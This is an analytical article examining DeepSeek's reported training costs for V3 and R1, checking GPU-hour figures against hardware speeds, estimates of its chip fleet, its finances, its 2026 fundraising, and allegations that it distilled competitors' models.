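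The same paper gives a measured speed for the whole cluster of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, the same as before, which leaves no time for anything to go wrong. DeepSeek also reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and 14.8 times 180,000 is exactly 2,664,000. The company appears to have multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens rather than adding up the hours the cluster actually ran.

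Any time lost to breakdowns and restarts would then be missing from the total. DeepSeek wrote that the training was stable and that it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model, but chips and network links can fail even when training is stable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the chips training a newer model ran at 21 percent of peak in steady operation but averaged 18 percent with the slow periods after restarts included. If V3 had lost the same share of time, its total would rise to about 3.2 million GPU-hours, or $6.5 million.

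These checks show that the published numbers are consistent with each other and with the hardware. Outsiders can also confirm the model's size, because anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but they have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and the GPU-hours. If the token count is right, the GPU-hours cannot be far wrong, since chips in large training runs rarely work much more or less efficiently than V3's did. To hide a much more expensive run, DeepSeek would have had to understate the tokens. Training on twice as many would have cost about $11 million. A final run worth $100 million would have needed nearly 280 trillion tokens at the reported speed, while Meta reports using a little over 15 trillion to train Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024.

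### What outsiders found

In January 2025, when suspicion of DeepSeek was at its height, the research group Epoch AI examined the published details in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. It found that the cluster size and training cost were about what one would expect for a model of V3's design, and that there was "no evidence they are underreporting costs". If anything, it argued, the cost was high, because training ran at only 23 percent of the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which V3 used for much of its arithmetic. That calculation assumed a slower version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later made clear that DeepSeek had the faster version, for which the figure is about 17 percent.

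Epoch AI also responded to the common objection that V3 seemed too good for the amount of computing used to train it. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better methods, since the Llama model lacked many of V3's design features, and possibly to better data.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* tested the figure another way, using general formulas for how compute grows with model size and data. For a model like V3, these predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The paper called the agreement with DeepSeek's figures "remarkably good" and concluded that V3 followed the known scaling laws. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the paper estimated V3's training data at 20 tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters. That rule came from research on models that use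 all their parameters for every token, whereas V3 uses only some of them.

A speed test from outside DeepSeek is stronger evidence because it does not depend on DeepSeek's measurements. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes Nvidia's open-source training software and includes a test of V3's design on 1,024 H100s with 8-bit arithmetic. Each chip performed 368 trillion operations a second. At that speed, V3's pre-training would take between 2.8 and 3.1 million GPU-hours, depending on how one counts the attention arithmetic. DeepSeek's figure of 2.66 million is 5 to 15 percent lower, even though its chips had slower links, which is impressive but plausible. By the time of the test, DeepSeek had published much of its own communication software, which makes it easier for others to approach its speed.

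In 2026, the industry group MLCommons (2026), which runs standard speed tests for AI hardware, also adopted V3 as a training benchmark. Companies that enter start from a partly prepared copy of the finished model and train it briefly on a public dataset. The benchmark measures how efficiently hardware can train V3, but not how much training V3 needs from scratch. Nobody outside DeepSeek appears to have repeated the full run, and an exact repeat is impossible because DeepSeek has not released the training data.

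### How DeepSeek kept the cost down

Most of V3's parameters are in its "experts", small sub-networks that specialise during training. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, each token passes through one expert shared by all tokens and 8 others that a routing function picks from 256. By Epoch AI's count, the selectable experts hold 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, and each token uses one in 32 of those parameters. Training a model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would take about 4 trillion operations per token, sixteen times as many as V3.

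The design saves computing only if the tokens spread fairly evenly over the experts. When too many go to one expert, the chip that holds it falls behind and the others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly used a simpler correction, which slightly lowered the routing scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones after each training step.

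DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. An H800 can process these up to twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and they take half the memory. But they risk larger rounding errors. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number in a group can leave the rest with hardly any precision. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, and after every 128 multiplications it moved the running sum into a more precise format. It kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention, at higher precision.

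The company first tested this method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit training. The $5.6 million figure excludes trials like these. At V3's training speed, one trial of the larger of the two models would have taken about 100,000 GPU-hours.

Compressed attention reduced training costs less. As a language model generates text, it stores information about every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. V3 stores a compressed version that needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Zhao and colleagues. DeepSeek adopted the technique mainly to make the finished model cheap to run, though compressing another part of attention also saved some memory in training. The technique probably helped more with R1, which had to generate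 long answers during training.

The H800's slow links were a particular problem for a model with so many experts. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so nearly every token had to travel to other chips and back in every layer. The network between servers was even slower than the H800's links inside a server. Epoch AI estimated that sending the tokens to their experts over that network would alone take 11 days. Returning them and running the correction phase would multiply that time, so communication could have taken longer than the whole 54-day run.

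DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to experts on no more than four servers. A token crossed the slow network once for each server, and faster links inside the server then carried it to the right chips. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing data in 8-bit form, which halved its size. It hid most of the remaining delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a chip compute on one batch of data while another is in transit. Without this overlap, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

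For these workarounds, DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 during training to manage traffic between chips, and those units could do no other work. It also avoided a common way of splitting the calculations within a layer across several chips, because that method needs fast links.

Only the work on communication addresses a weakness specific to the H800. The mixture-of-experts design and the 8-bit arithmetic would also save money on an H100. A general shortage of chips could still have encouraged DeepSeek to use them, and Zhao and colleagues give some support for that. They wrote that DeepSeek designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs but installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". Lambert listed the main techniques in Interconnects and thought it debatable which had contributed most to V3's efficiency. He also noted that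 8-bit training gives less than the theoretical doubling in practice, because developers can convert only part of the calculation.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B, which took about eleven times as many GPU-hours to train as V3, is the fairest comparison available. Both companies published the GPU-hours for a finished model, Meta's H100s compute at the same speed as DeepSeek's H800s, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. Comparing GPU-hours also requires no assumption about prices.

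DeepSeek's advantage came from doing less work per token, not from running its chips faster. By DeepSeek's count, Llama needs 2,448 billion operations for each token, almost ten times the 250 billion that V3 needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 380 to 430 trillion operations a second per chip, and DeepSeek's 385 trillion is at the low end of that range. Meta reached those speeds with 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek used faster 8-bit arithmetic. The extra communication that DeepSeek's experts required seems to have offset most of the gain from 8-bit numbers.

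The rest of the gap may come from how the two companies counted GPU-hours. Notebookcheck puts Llama's total at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Spread over the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per GPU. This is 10 to 20 percent below the speeds Meta measured in operation, so Meta's GPU-hours probably include time lost to interruptions, and DeepSeek's probably do not.

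Since V3 was also the better model, the comparison shows that DeepSeek's design was far more efficient than Meta's. It is much weaker evidence of an advantage over other leading American labs, because Meta had chosen a compute-heavy design. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used designs as efficient as DeepSeek's, but they have not published GPU-hours for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the models that V3 came closest to. The comparison also leaves out the experiments that DeepSeek and Meta ran before their final training runs.

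### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek put a price on R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. It was the first estimate the company had released of R1's training costs, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The calculation again uses H800s at an assumed $2 an hour. The figures also appear in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*:

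| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek first made an intermediate model, R1-Zero, from the pre-trained V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read, so DeepSeek went back to the pre-trained V3, fine-tuned it on readable example answers, and applied reinforcement learning again to produce R1. The R1-Zero run took about 198 hours and the R1 run about 80, both on 512 H800s, which gives the GPU-hours in the table. The paper also mentions preparatory experiments on a smaller model, run on A100s, but the table does not count these experiments.

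In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this work cost about $1 million, more than three times DeepSeek's figure. Epoch did not know how many answers the model wrote in each training step, so it assumed 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier research. That implied 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero. To do that much computation in the 101,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, each chip would have to perform about 1,700 trillion operations a second. That is well above the H800's 16-bit peak and close to its 8-bit peak, so Epoch's estimate and DeepSeek's figure cannot both be right.

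The guess was probably too high, since the R1 paper gives 512 answers per step for a smaller model that DeepSeek trained in the same way as R1-Zero. Epoch AI's estimate of the time needed came much closer. It put the time at seven or eight days, based on the fact that a model writes its answers one token after another, however many chips are available. DeepSeek reported 198 hours, a little over eight days.

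The $294,000 comes on top of V3's cost, because both runs started from a model that had already had 2.66 million GPU-hours of pre-training. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* made this clear, but other outlets took the figure for the price of the whole model. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* said that $294,000 and 512 chips were "what it took". TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* contrasted the sum with the more than $100 million that Altman had given for training OpenAI's foundation models, which compares the last stage of one model's training with the whole training of another. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* opened by saying the figure had "completely shot down" Amodei's forecast that training a new model could one day cost $100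 billion.

Adding the two totals gives R1's equivalent of V3's $5.6 million, which is about $5.9 million for 2.9 million GPU-hours. V3 accounts for 95 percent of that cost.

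## What it cost to develop the models in full

The $5.9 million total for R1 covers only final training runs. The full development cost also includes earlier experiments and failed runs, the staff who carried them out, and data collection. Part of the cost of earlier models should also be counted, since DeepSeek worked out several of V3's methods on V2. Running the finished model for users is another large expense, but it is an operating cost rather than a development cost.

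A rental price of $2 per GPU-hour already covers the owner's spending on chips and electricity, so adding the price of the cluster or its electricity to a bill calculated at that rate counts the same expense twice.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development costs of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total, staff pay (including equity) 29 to 49 percent, and energy 2 to 6 percent. The main costs missing from DeepSeek's figure are therefore probably experiments and staff.

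### Experiments and staff

DeepSeek has not said how much computing its experiments used. The table applies three estimates based on other companies' experience to V3's $5.6 million.

| Assumption | Total computing cost for V3 |
|---|---|
| All development takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run | $7 million to $22 million |
| Experiments take 2 to 4 times the final run, on top of it | $17 million to $28 million |
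| The final run is 10 to 23 percent of research computing | $25 million to $58 million |

Cottier and colleagues gave the lowest range, which they based on what was known about older models such as GPT-3. The middle range is Lambert's, from Interconnects.

The highest range has the best evidence. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish when they listed their shares. It divides the estimated cost of training each company's released models by the company's reported spending on research computing, which gives 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax's share is uncertain because much of it comes from a video generator whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the video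 models, the share drops to about 12 percent. These percentages also account for research that never led to a released model, so they come closer to what a company pays to produce one.

Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. At $330,000 each, the median Cottier and colleagues assumed for American laboratories, their pay would total $46 million a year. DeepSeek pays some people very well by Chinese standards and has allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, but its average pay is unknown.

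A year of staff costs plus the highest range for computing costs comes to roughly $35 million to $100 million for V3. That is six to eighteen times the published figure, and it excludes data and any idle hardware.

### Renting, buying and depreciation

The estimates that run to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars mostly count the purchase of chips rather than the cost of developing the models. V3 used 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Lambert gives a market price of $30,000 for an H100. If an H800 cost about the same, buying the 2,048 chips cost about $61 million.

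The run lasted less than two months, though, and DeepSeek still had the chips afterwards. An accountant would charge the run only for the value they lost in that time. Cottier and colleagues estimate it with this formula:

depreciation ≈ value of a chip at the start × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as newer ones offer more computing for the money. Nvidia could not legally sell H800s to China after October 2023, so DeepSeek's were probably about a year old when the run began. By this method a year-old chip keeps 72 percent of its price, or $21,700:

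$21,700 × 318 × 0.32 ≈ $2.2 million

Using the same chips for the same work thus costs $5.6 million if they are rented, $61 million if they are bought, or $2.2 million if only their lost value is counted. Adding servers, networking and power could roughly double the last two figures. According to Cottier and colleagues, chips account for only 44 percent of hardware and energy costs on average.

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, and that the final training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the run's share of the hardware cost. DeepSeek looks about 140 times cheaper than OpenAI if V3's $5.6 million is compared with the $800 million, but far more expensive if the price of all DeepSeek's servers is compared with the $40 million. People made both kinds of comparison in early 2025.

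### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's spending appeared four days after Nvidia's shares fell, in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). They were confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs, and they put the capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. A figure of $1.3 billion also circulated, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same server estimate rather than an additional cost or an independent estimate.

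DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, research, training and serving users, so none of these sums is the cost of a single model. Some headlines nevertheless presented the $1.6 billion as the real cost of V3, which is as misleading as presenting the $5.6 million as DeepSeek's whole budget.

SemiAnalysis started with the number of chips it believed DeepSeek could use, about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, and estimated what the servers would cost to buy and run. The detailed model is behind a paywall, but the published totals allow a rough test. Dividing the $1.6 billion purchase cost by 50,000 gives $32,000 a chip, which is believable for an H100 but high for the weaker and cheaper H20. If the $944 million operating cost were for a single year, running each chip would cost $2.15 an hour, more than the rent DeepSeek assumed, which would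 cover the hardware as well. The $944 million must therefore cover several years. Over four years, it would come to a reasonable 54 cents an hour per chip.

The number of chips matters far more than any of these prices, since every 10,000 chips overcounted would add about $320 million to the server cost. SemiAnalysis had good contacts in the chip trade, but it published no documents to support its count. It also argued that DeepSeek had left the computing used for R1 out of its paper because the figure would show that the company had more GPUs than its account implied. Eight months later, DeepSeek reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, only about a twentieth of V3's total. If that figure is honest, the argument was wrong, because publishing it would not have revealed any extra GPUs.

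Sceptics also objected that High-Flyer's fees could hardly have paid for so much hardware. Press reports in early 2025 put the fund's assets at about $8 billion. At typical hedge fund rates of 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits, a year with a 10 percent return would bring in $320 million. Even if it spent none of that on staff, High-Flyer would have needed five such years to buy $1.6 billion of servers.

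The fee calculation may understate what High-Flyer could spend. The firm began buying chips on a large scale in 2021, so it could spread the cost, and the owners of a trading firm can also invest their own money and keep all the profit. Later evidence suggests that Liang Wenfeng had much more money than the calculation allows for. According to TrendForce, he put 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of his own into DeepSeek's first funding round in 2026. But High-Flyer may have earned much of that after January 2025, and having enough money to buy the servers doesn't prove that it bought them.

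### Lambert's $500 million and the 2025 accounts

Lambert estimated that DeepSeek's operations cost roughly $500 million a year. He thought its GPUs, at $30,000 each, had probably cost over $1 billion, which put computing alone at hundreds of millions of dollars a year at least. Staff and electricity for a cluster of more than 10,000 chips would each add over $10 million. He said that he didn't know Chinese business costs well or whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips.

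In August 2026 the technology publication The Information obtained figures from people who knew DeepSeek's finances. DeepSeek has not confirmed them. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, they put the company's 2025 loss at 935 million yuan, on revenue of roughly 48 million yuan, a tenth of the figure in the title. Its costs for the year would therefore have been about 980 million yuan ($136 million). *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds from the same reporting that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on AI infrastructure in 2025, including rented servers and purchased chips.

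These amounts are hard to reconcile with the earlier estimates. If DeepSeek had owned $1.6 billion of servers and written them off over four years, the servers would have cost it $400 million in 2025, almost three times its apparent total costs. Perhaps High-Flyer owned the older chips and bore their cost, which would fit SemiAnalysis's description of shared hardware. Otherwise, SemiAnalysis's and Lambert's estimates were both too high. The reported accounts don't show which explanation is right, but they make it unlikely that DeepSeek itself spent $500 million in 2025.

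Spending then rose steeply. In the first seven months of 2026 DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on infrastructure, as much as SemiAnalysis's estimate for all the servers it had in early 2025. It reported a loss of only 715 million yuan for those months on revenue of 475 million, which implies costs of about 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million), a small fraction of the infrastructure spending. Most of the money must have gone on equipment or advance payments that will appear as costs in later years. A report could therefore correctly give DeepSeek's spending in 2026 as either about $180 million or $1.6 billion.

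### American spending on the same terms

The fairest first comparison is between final training runs. Dario Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, perhaps four to eight times as much as V3. OpenAI spent far more on GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. At $2 per chip-hour, running 60,000 H100s for four months would cost about $350 million, or sixty times V3's figure.

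Final training runs were a small part of OpenAI's spending on training and research. Epoch AI put that spending at about $5 billion, using press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents gave $3 billion for training and a further sum for research, which Epoch put at about $2 billion. Epoch estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025 cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total. The total is approximate because the investor documents dated from September 2024 and relied on forecasts for the last months of the year.

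More figures have come out since, and the table puts DeepSeek beside them.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | Research and training |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | Research and training |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $7.33 billion | All computing and infrastructure |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Research and training |
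| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Research and training |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about $170 million | All AI infrastructure, including purchases |
| DeepSeek | January to July 2026 | about $1.6 billion | All AI infrastructure, including purchases |

OpenAI's 2025 figure is from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, and Anthropic's is from its share prospectus, as reported in Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. OpenAI's total costs reached $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and nearly half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

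On these numbers, DeepSeek looks even cheaper by total spending than by the cost of the final run alone. Anthropic spent over forty times as much on computing in 2025 as DeepSeek did on infrastructure. Demand explains part of the difference, because Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion of revenue that year and needed chips to serve its customers. OpenAI's $9 billion excludes computing used to serve customers and is still more than fifty times DeepSeek's figure.

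The comparison understates DeepSeek's spending if it was using chips that High-Flyer had paid for. If SemiAnalysis was right about the servers, adding a year's depreciation ($400 million) and a year's operation ($236 million) brings DeepSeek's total for 2025 to about $800 million, which is still less than a tenth of OpenAI's. The 2025 figures do not support Amodei's claim, made in January 2025, that DeepSeek's spending as a company, unlike its spending on one model, was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. DeepSeek was spending about as much as MiniMax and Z.ai, two much less famous Chinese companies.

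### What copying could have saved

Some critics explained the low cost differently, saying DeepSeek had used American models to train its own. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Companies commonly and legitimately do this with their own models, but OpenAI's terms of service forbid competitors to use its outputs this way.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the evidence "substantial". Neither published the evidence. A committee of the House of Representatives repeated the accusation that April, and in February 2026 OpenAI told the same committee that DeepSeek was still trying to extract its models' outputs. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts for more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. By far the largest campaign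 Anthropic described was MiniMax's, at over 13 million exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek, but each can also see customer records that nobody else can.

DeepSeek's revised R1 paper acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies that DeepSeek deliberately added such answers in the last phase of pre-training. Patel and colleagues thought some of the data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that so much ChatGPT text is now on the web that deliberate use is hard to prove, and that a developer may prefer to keep such text if it improves the model.

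Even if DeepSeek used distillation, that could not have made the $5.6 million figure false. A chip takes as long to process a sentence written by ChatGPT as one written by a person, so V3's GPU-hours would have been the same. DeepSeek also could not have bought most of its training text from OpenAI. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would have cost $148 million at GPT-4o's late-2024 list price of $10 per million output tokens.

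Small amounts of copied text are cheap and can still be valuable in the later stages of training. DeepSeek showed this when it turned small, ordinary models into reasoning models with about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, the same number of answers from GPT-4o would have cost $40,000, and experts would have needed years to write them by hand. At the same length, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported would total about 750 million tokens, or one for every 20,000 used to pre-train V3. Anthropic made its allegation fourteen months after V3's release, and the allegation does not show that V3 learned anything from Claude.

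The larger saving would come from running fewer experiments. Denain and Wu write that a company behind the frontier can skip much of the trial and error by learning from leaders' publications, studying their models or training on their outputs. They therefore expect such a company to spend a larger share of its computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so they consider the evidence inconclusive. DeepSeek has never published the numbers needed to test whether it fits.

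R1's training method limits how much copying can explain. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate during its reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, the model that R1 rivalled. ChatGPT text in V3's data may have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but DeepSeek still had to pay for the reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models, it mostly avoided having to repeat OpenAI's earlier spending on research and human-written examples, and its own costs would be a poor guide to what a company without such a model to learn from would have to pay.

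### The money raised in 2026

In five months of 2026, DeepSeek raised more than any estimate of its earlier spending. It has never publicly detailed the first round, but Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), based on a required stock exchange filing by a Chinese luggage maker that had invested indirectly. Liang contributed the most, 20 billion yuan, followed by Tencent with 10 billion. A second round raised $15 billion, nearly double the original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

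Most of what is known about what the money was for comes from people who dealt with the company. Fan and Li mention an ambitious expansion that includes more computing capacity. This agrees with what Liang said about resources in the leaked minutes of his investor meeting. 黄 cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek would use the proceeds of a share listing for computing, research and keeping its staff. The company had about 300 employees by then, twice as many as SemiAnalysis counted in early 2025, and one team alone was advertising around 150 more jobs.

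China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026) puts the planned expansion at about one gigawatt of computing capacity. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would power about 700,000 of them. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $21 billion, close to the $22 billion DeepSeek raised in the two rounds. Using Huawei's chips would change the estimate, but the expansion would still cost billions.

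DeepSeek could not have paid for this from sales. Its annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by September, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, while its infrastructure spending was running at almost three times that. American companies were operating on a much larger scale. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

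The 2026 funding rounds are weak evidence of what V3 cost, because a company raises money for what it plans to do next. They are better evidence against the conclusion many investors drew in January 2025, that a developer could stay near the frontier on a few million dollars. DeepSeek already had its efficient methods and still sought billions to buy more computing power.

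## How many chips DeepSeek has had

DeepSeek has never published an inventory of its chips. Figures for its fleet range from about 2,000 to 50,000, partly because some count the chips used in one training run and others count every chip available to DeepSeek or High-Flyer.

Raw counts also mix fast chips with slow ones, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Each chip counts in proportion to its total processing performance (TPP), so the H100, H800 and H200 count as one, an A100 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. This measure suits training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, but it undervalues chips with fast memory when they are used to answer users' queries.

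### High-Flyer's A100s and the V3 cluster

The earliest figure, about 10,000 A100s, is also the least disputed. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a profile in a Chinese business publication, describes two computers that the hedge fund built. Firefly I had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II, two years later, had the A100s and cost 1 billion yuan, or about 100,000 yuan a chip. That was about $15,500 at the 2021 exchange rate, a believable price for an A100 with its share of the servers and network. The chip count presumably came from High-Flyer, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give the same count and date the purchase to 2021.

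The 10,000 A100s have about as much computing power as 3,200 H100s. They are equivalent to fewer H100s for a model like V3, because the A100 has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used.

The V3 report of December 2024 disclosed another 2,048 H800s. This figure comes from DeepSeek and is consistent with the published GPU-hours, but it covers only the cluster that trained V3. DeepSeek could have had other chips elsewhere. Its engineers Zhao and colleagues described a network with most of its places for GPUs unfilled, which hints that the company was short of H800s.

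### How 50,000 Hoppers became 50,000 H100s

The figure of 50,000 is older than the V3 report. In late 2024 ChinaTalk published an English translation of Yu's interview with Liang, and its introduction cited a guess of "50k Hopper GPUs" by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Alexandr Wang made his claim of 50,000 H100s, which Zafar reported, two months later, and gave no source or method. He may have had private information, but he was more likely repeating Patel's number but naming the wrong chip, as Dario Amodei did before correcting himself. If so, Wang's and Amodei's figures are not independent evidence for Patel's guess.

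*DeepSeek interview* (2025), an anonymous text posted online the same week, dismissed Wang's figure and gave a much lower estimate of 10,000 old A100s and "possibly 3,000 H800 cards before the ban". Together, these amount to about 6,200 H100-equivalents. The text cites only "public information" and assumes that DeepSeek broke no rules in buying chips, so its estimate is better read as a minimum than as a count.

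On 31 January 2025 Patel and colleagues gave a breakdown of their figure. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. The only other Hopper chip they mentioned was the H20, so the remaining 30,000 were presumably H20s. In H100-equivalents:

10,000 × 1 + 10,000 × 1 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500

Wang's figure was therefore about twice as large as the estimate it seems to have come from. The H20s make up 60 percent of the chips but contribute only 4,500 to the total, less than a fifth. Adding High-Flyer's A100s would bring the total to nearly 28,000.

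The same fleet is worth many more H100s when used for serving users, because the H20's memory is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100's. Measured by memory speed, the 50,000 Hoppers are equivalent to about 55,000 H100s. A statement that DeepSeek had "the equivalent of" some number of H100s therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of work.

Patel and colleagues published no documents to support their count. They wrote of chips that DeepSeek had "access to" at more than one site, which could include chips it didn't own. They also wrote that it had "orders for many more H20's", and it isn't clear whether all of the 30,000 had arrived. Supply would not have been a problem, since by their account Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in the previous nine months. Their best public evidence for a large fleet was DeepSeek's job advertisements, in which the company claimed access to tens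 of thousands of GPUs. DeepSeek was trying to attract researchers and may have counted the 10,000 A100s in that total.

### What DeepSeek's known work required

V3's training cost is compatible with either a small fleet or a large one. A fleet of 20,000 H800s running all year would provide

20,000 × 8,760 hours = 175 million GPU-hours

V3's full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 1.6 percent of what the 20,000 chips could supply in a year. They could have finished it in about six days if the work had been split perfectly among them. Adding R1's 147,000 GPU-hours raises the share to 1.7 percent. DeepSeek could therefore have reported V3's cost honestly while owning ten times as many chips as it used for the run.

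A small number of chips would also have been enough for the research behind V3. Other developers' final training runs used 10 to 23 percent of their research computing. If V3's did too, the research, including the final run, took 12 to 28 million GPU-hours, which 1,400 to 3,200 H800s could supply in a year.

DeepSeek also needed chips to serve users, and its published figures allow an estimate of how many. ChinaTalk cites a February 2025 analysis in which the company calculated average daily revenue of $562,027 and a profit of 545 percent of costs. Revenue was therefore 6.45 times costs, which puts costs at about $87,000 a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek had assumed for V3, that pays for 43,600 chip-hours a day, or about 1,800 chips running around the clock. Even then, a month after R1 had made the company famous, its published work accounts for only a few thousand H800s at once.

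SemiAnalysis's count could still be right, because DeepSeek did not publish everything it was doing and High-Flyer needed chips for trading. But a fleet of fewer than 50,000 Hoppers could account for all the public evidence from early 2025.

In September 2025, alongside the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had used A100s in experiments. This supports the long-standing account of High-Flyer's purchase, but DeepSeek did not say how many A100s it had.

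### The investor meeting of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, Liang held a private online meeting with the investors in DeepSeek's first funding round. A transcript that spread on the Chinese internet in late July is the most detailed evidence of how many chips the company has had. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek had about 20,000 GPUs, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H series, and that most of them had arrived in the previous two months. He also says that Huawei had offered the company about 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips.

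The wording leaves some room for doubt. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* takes the unit to be the H100, which is the natural reading. If the unit were the H800 or H200, the total would be the same, but 20,000 H20s would be equivalent to only 3,000 H100s. Digital Citizen also writes that "much" of the capacity was new, which is weaker than "most". If Liang said "most", DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in mid-March 2026.

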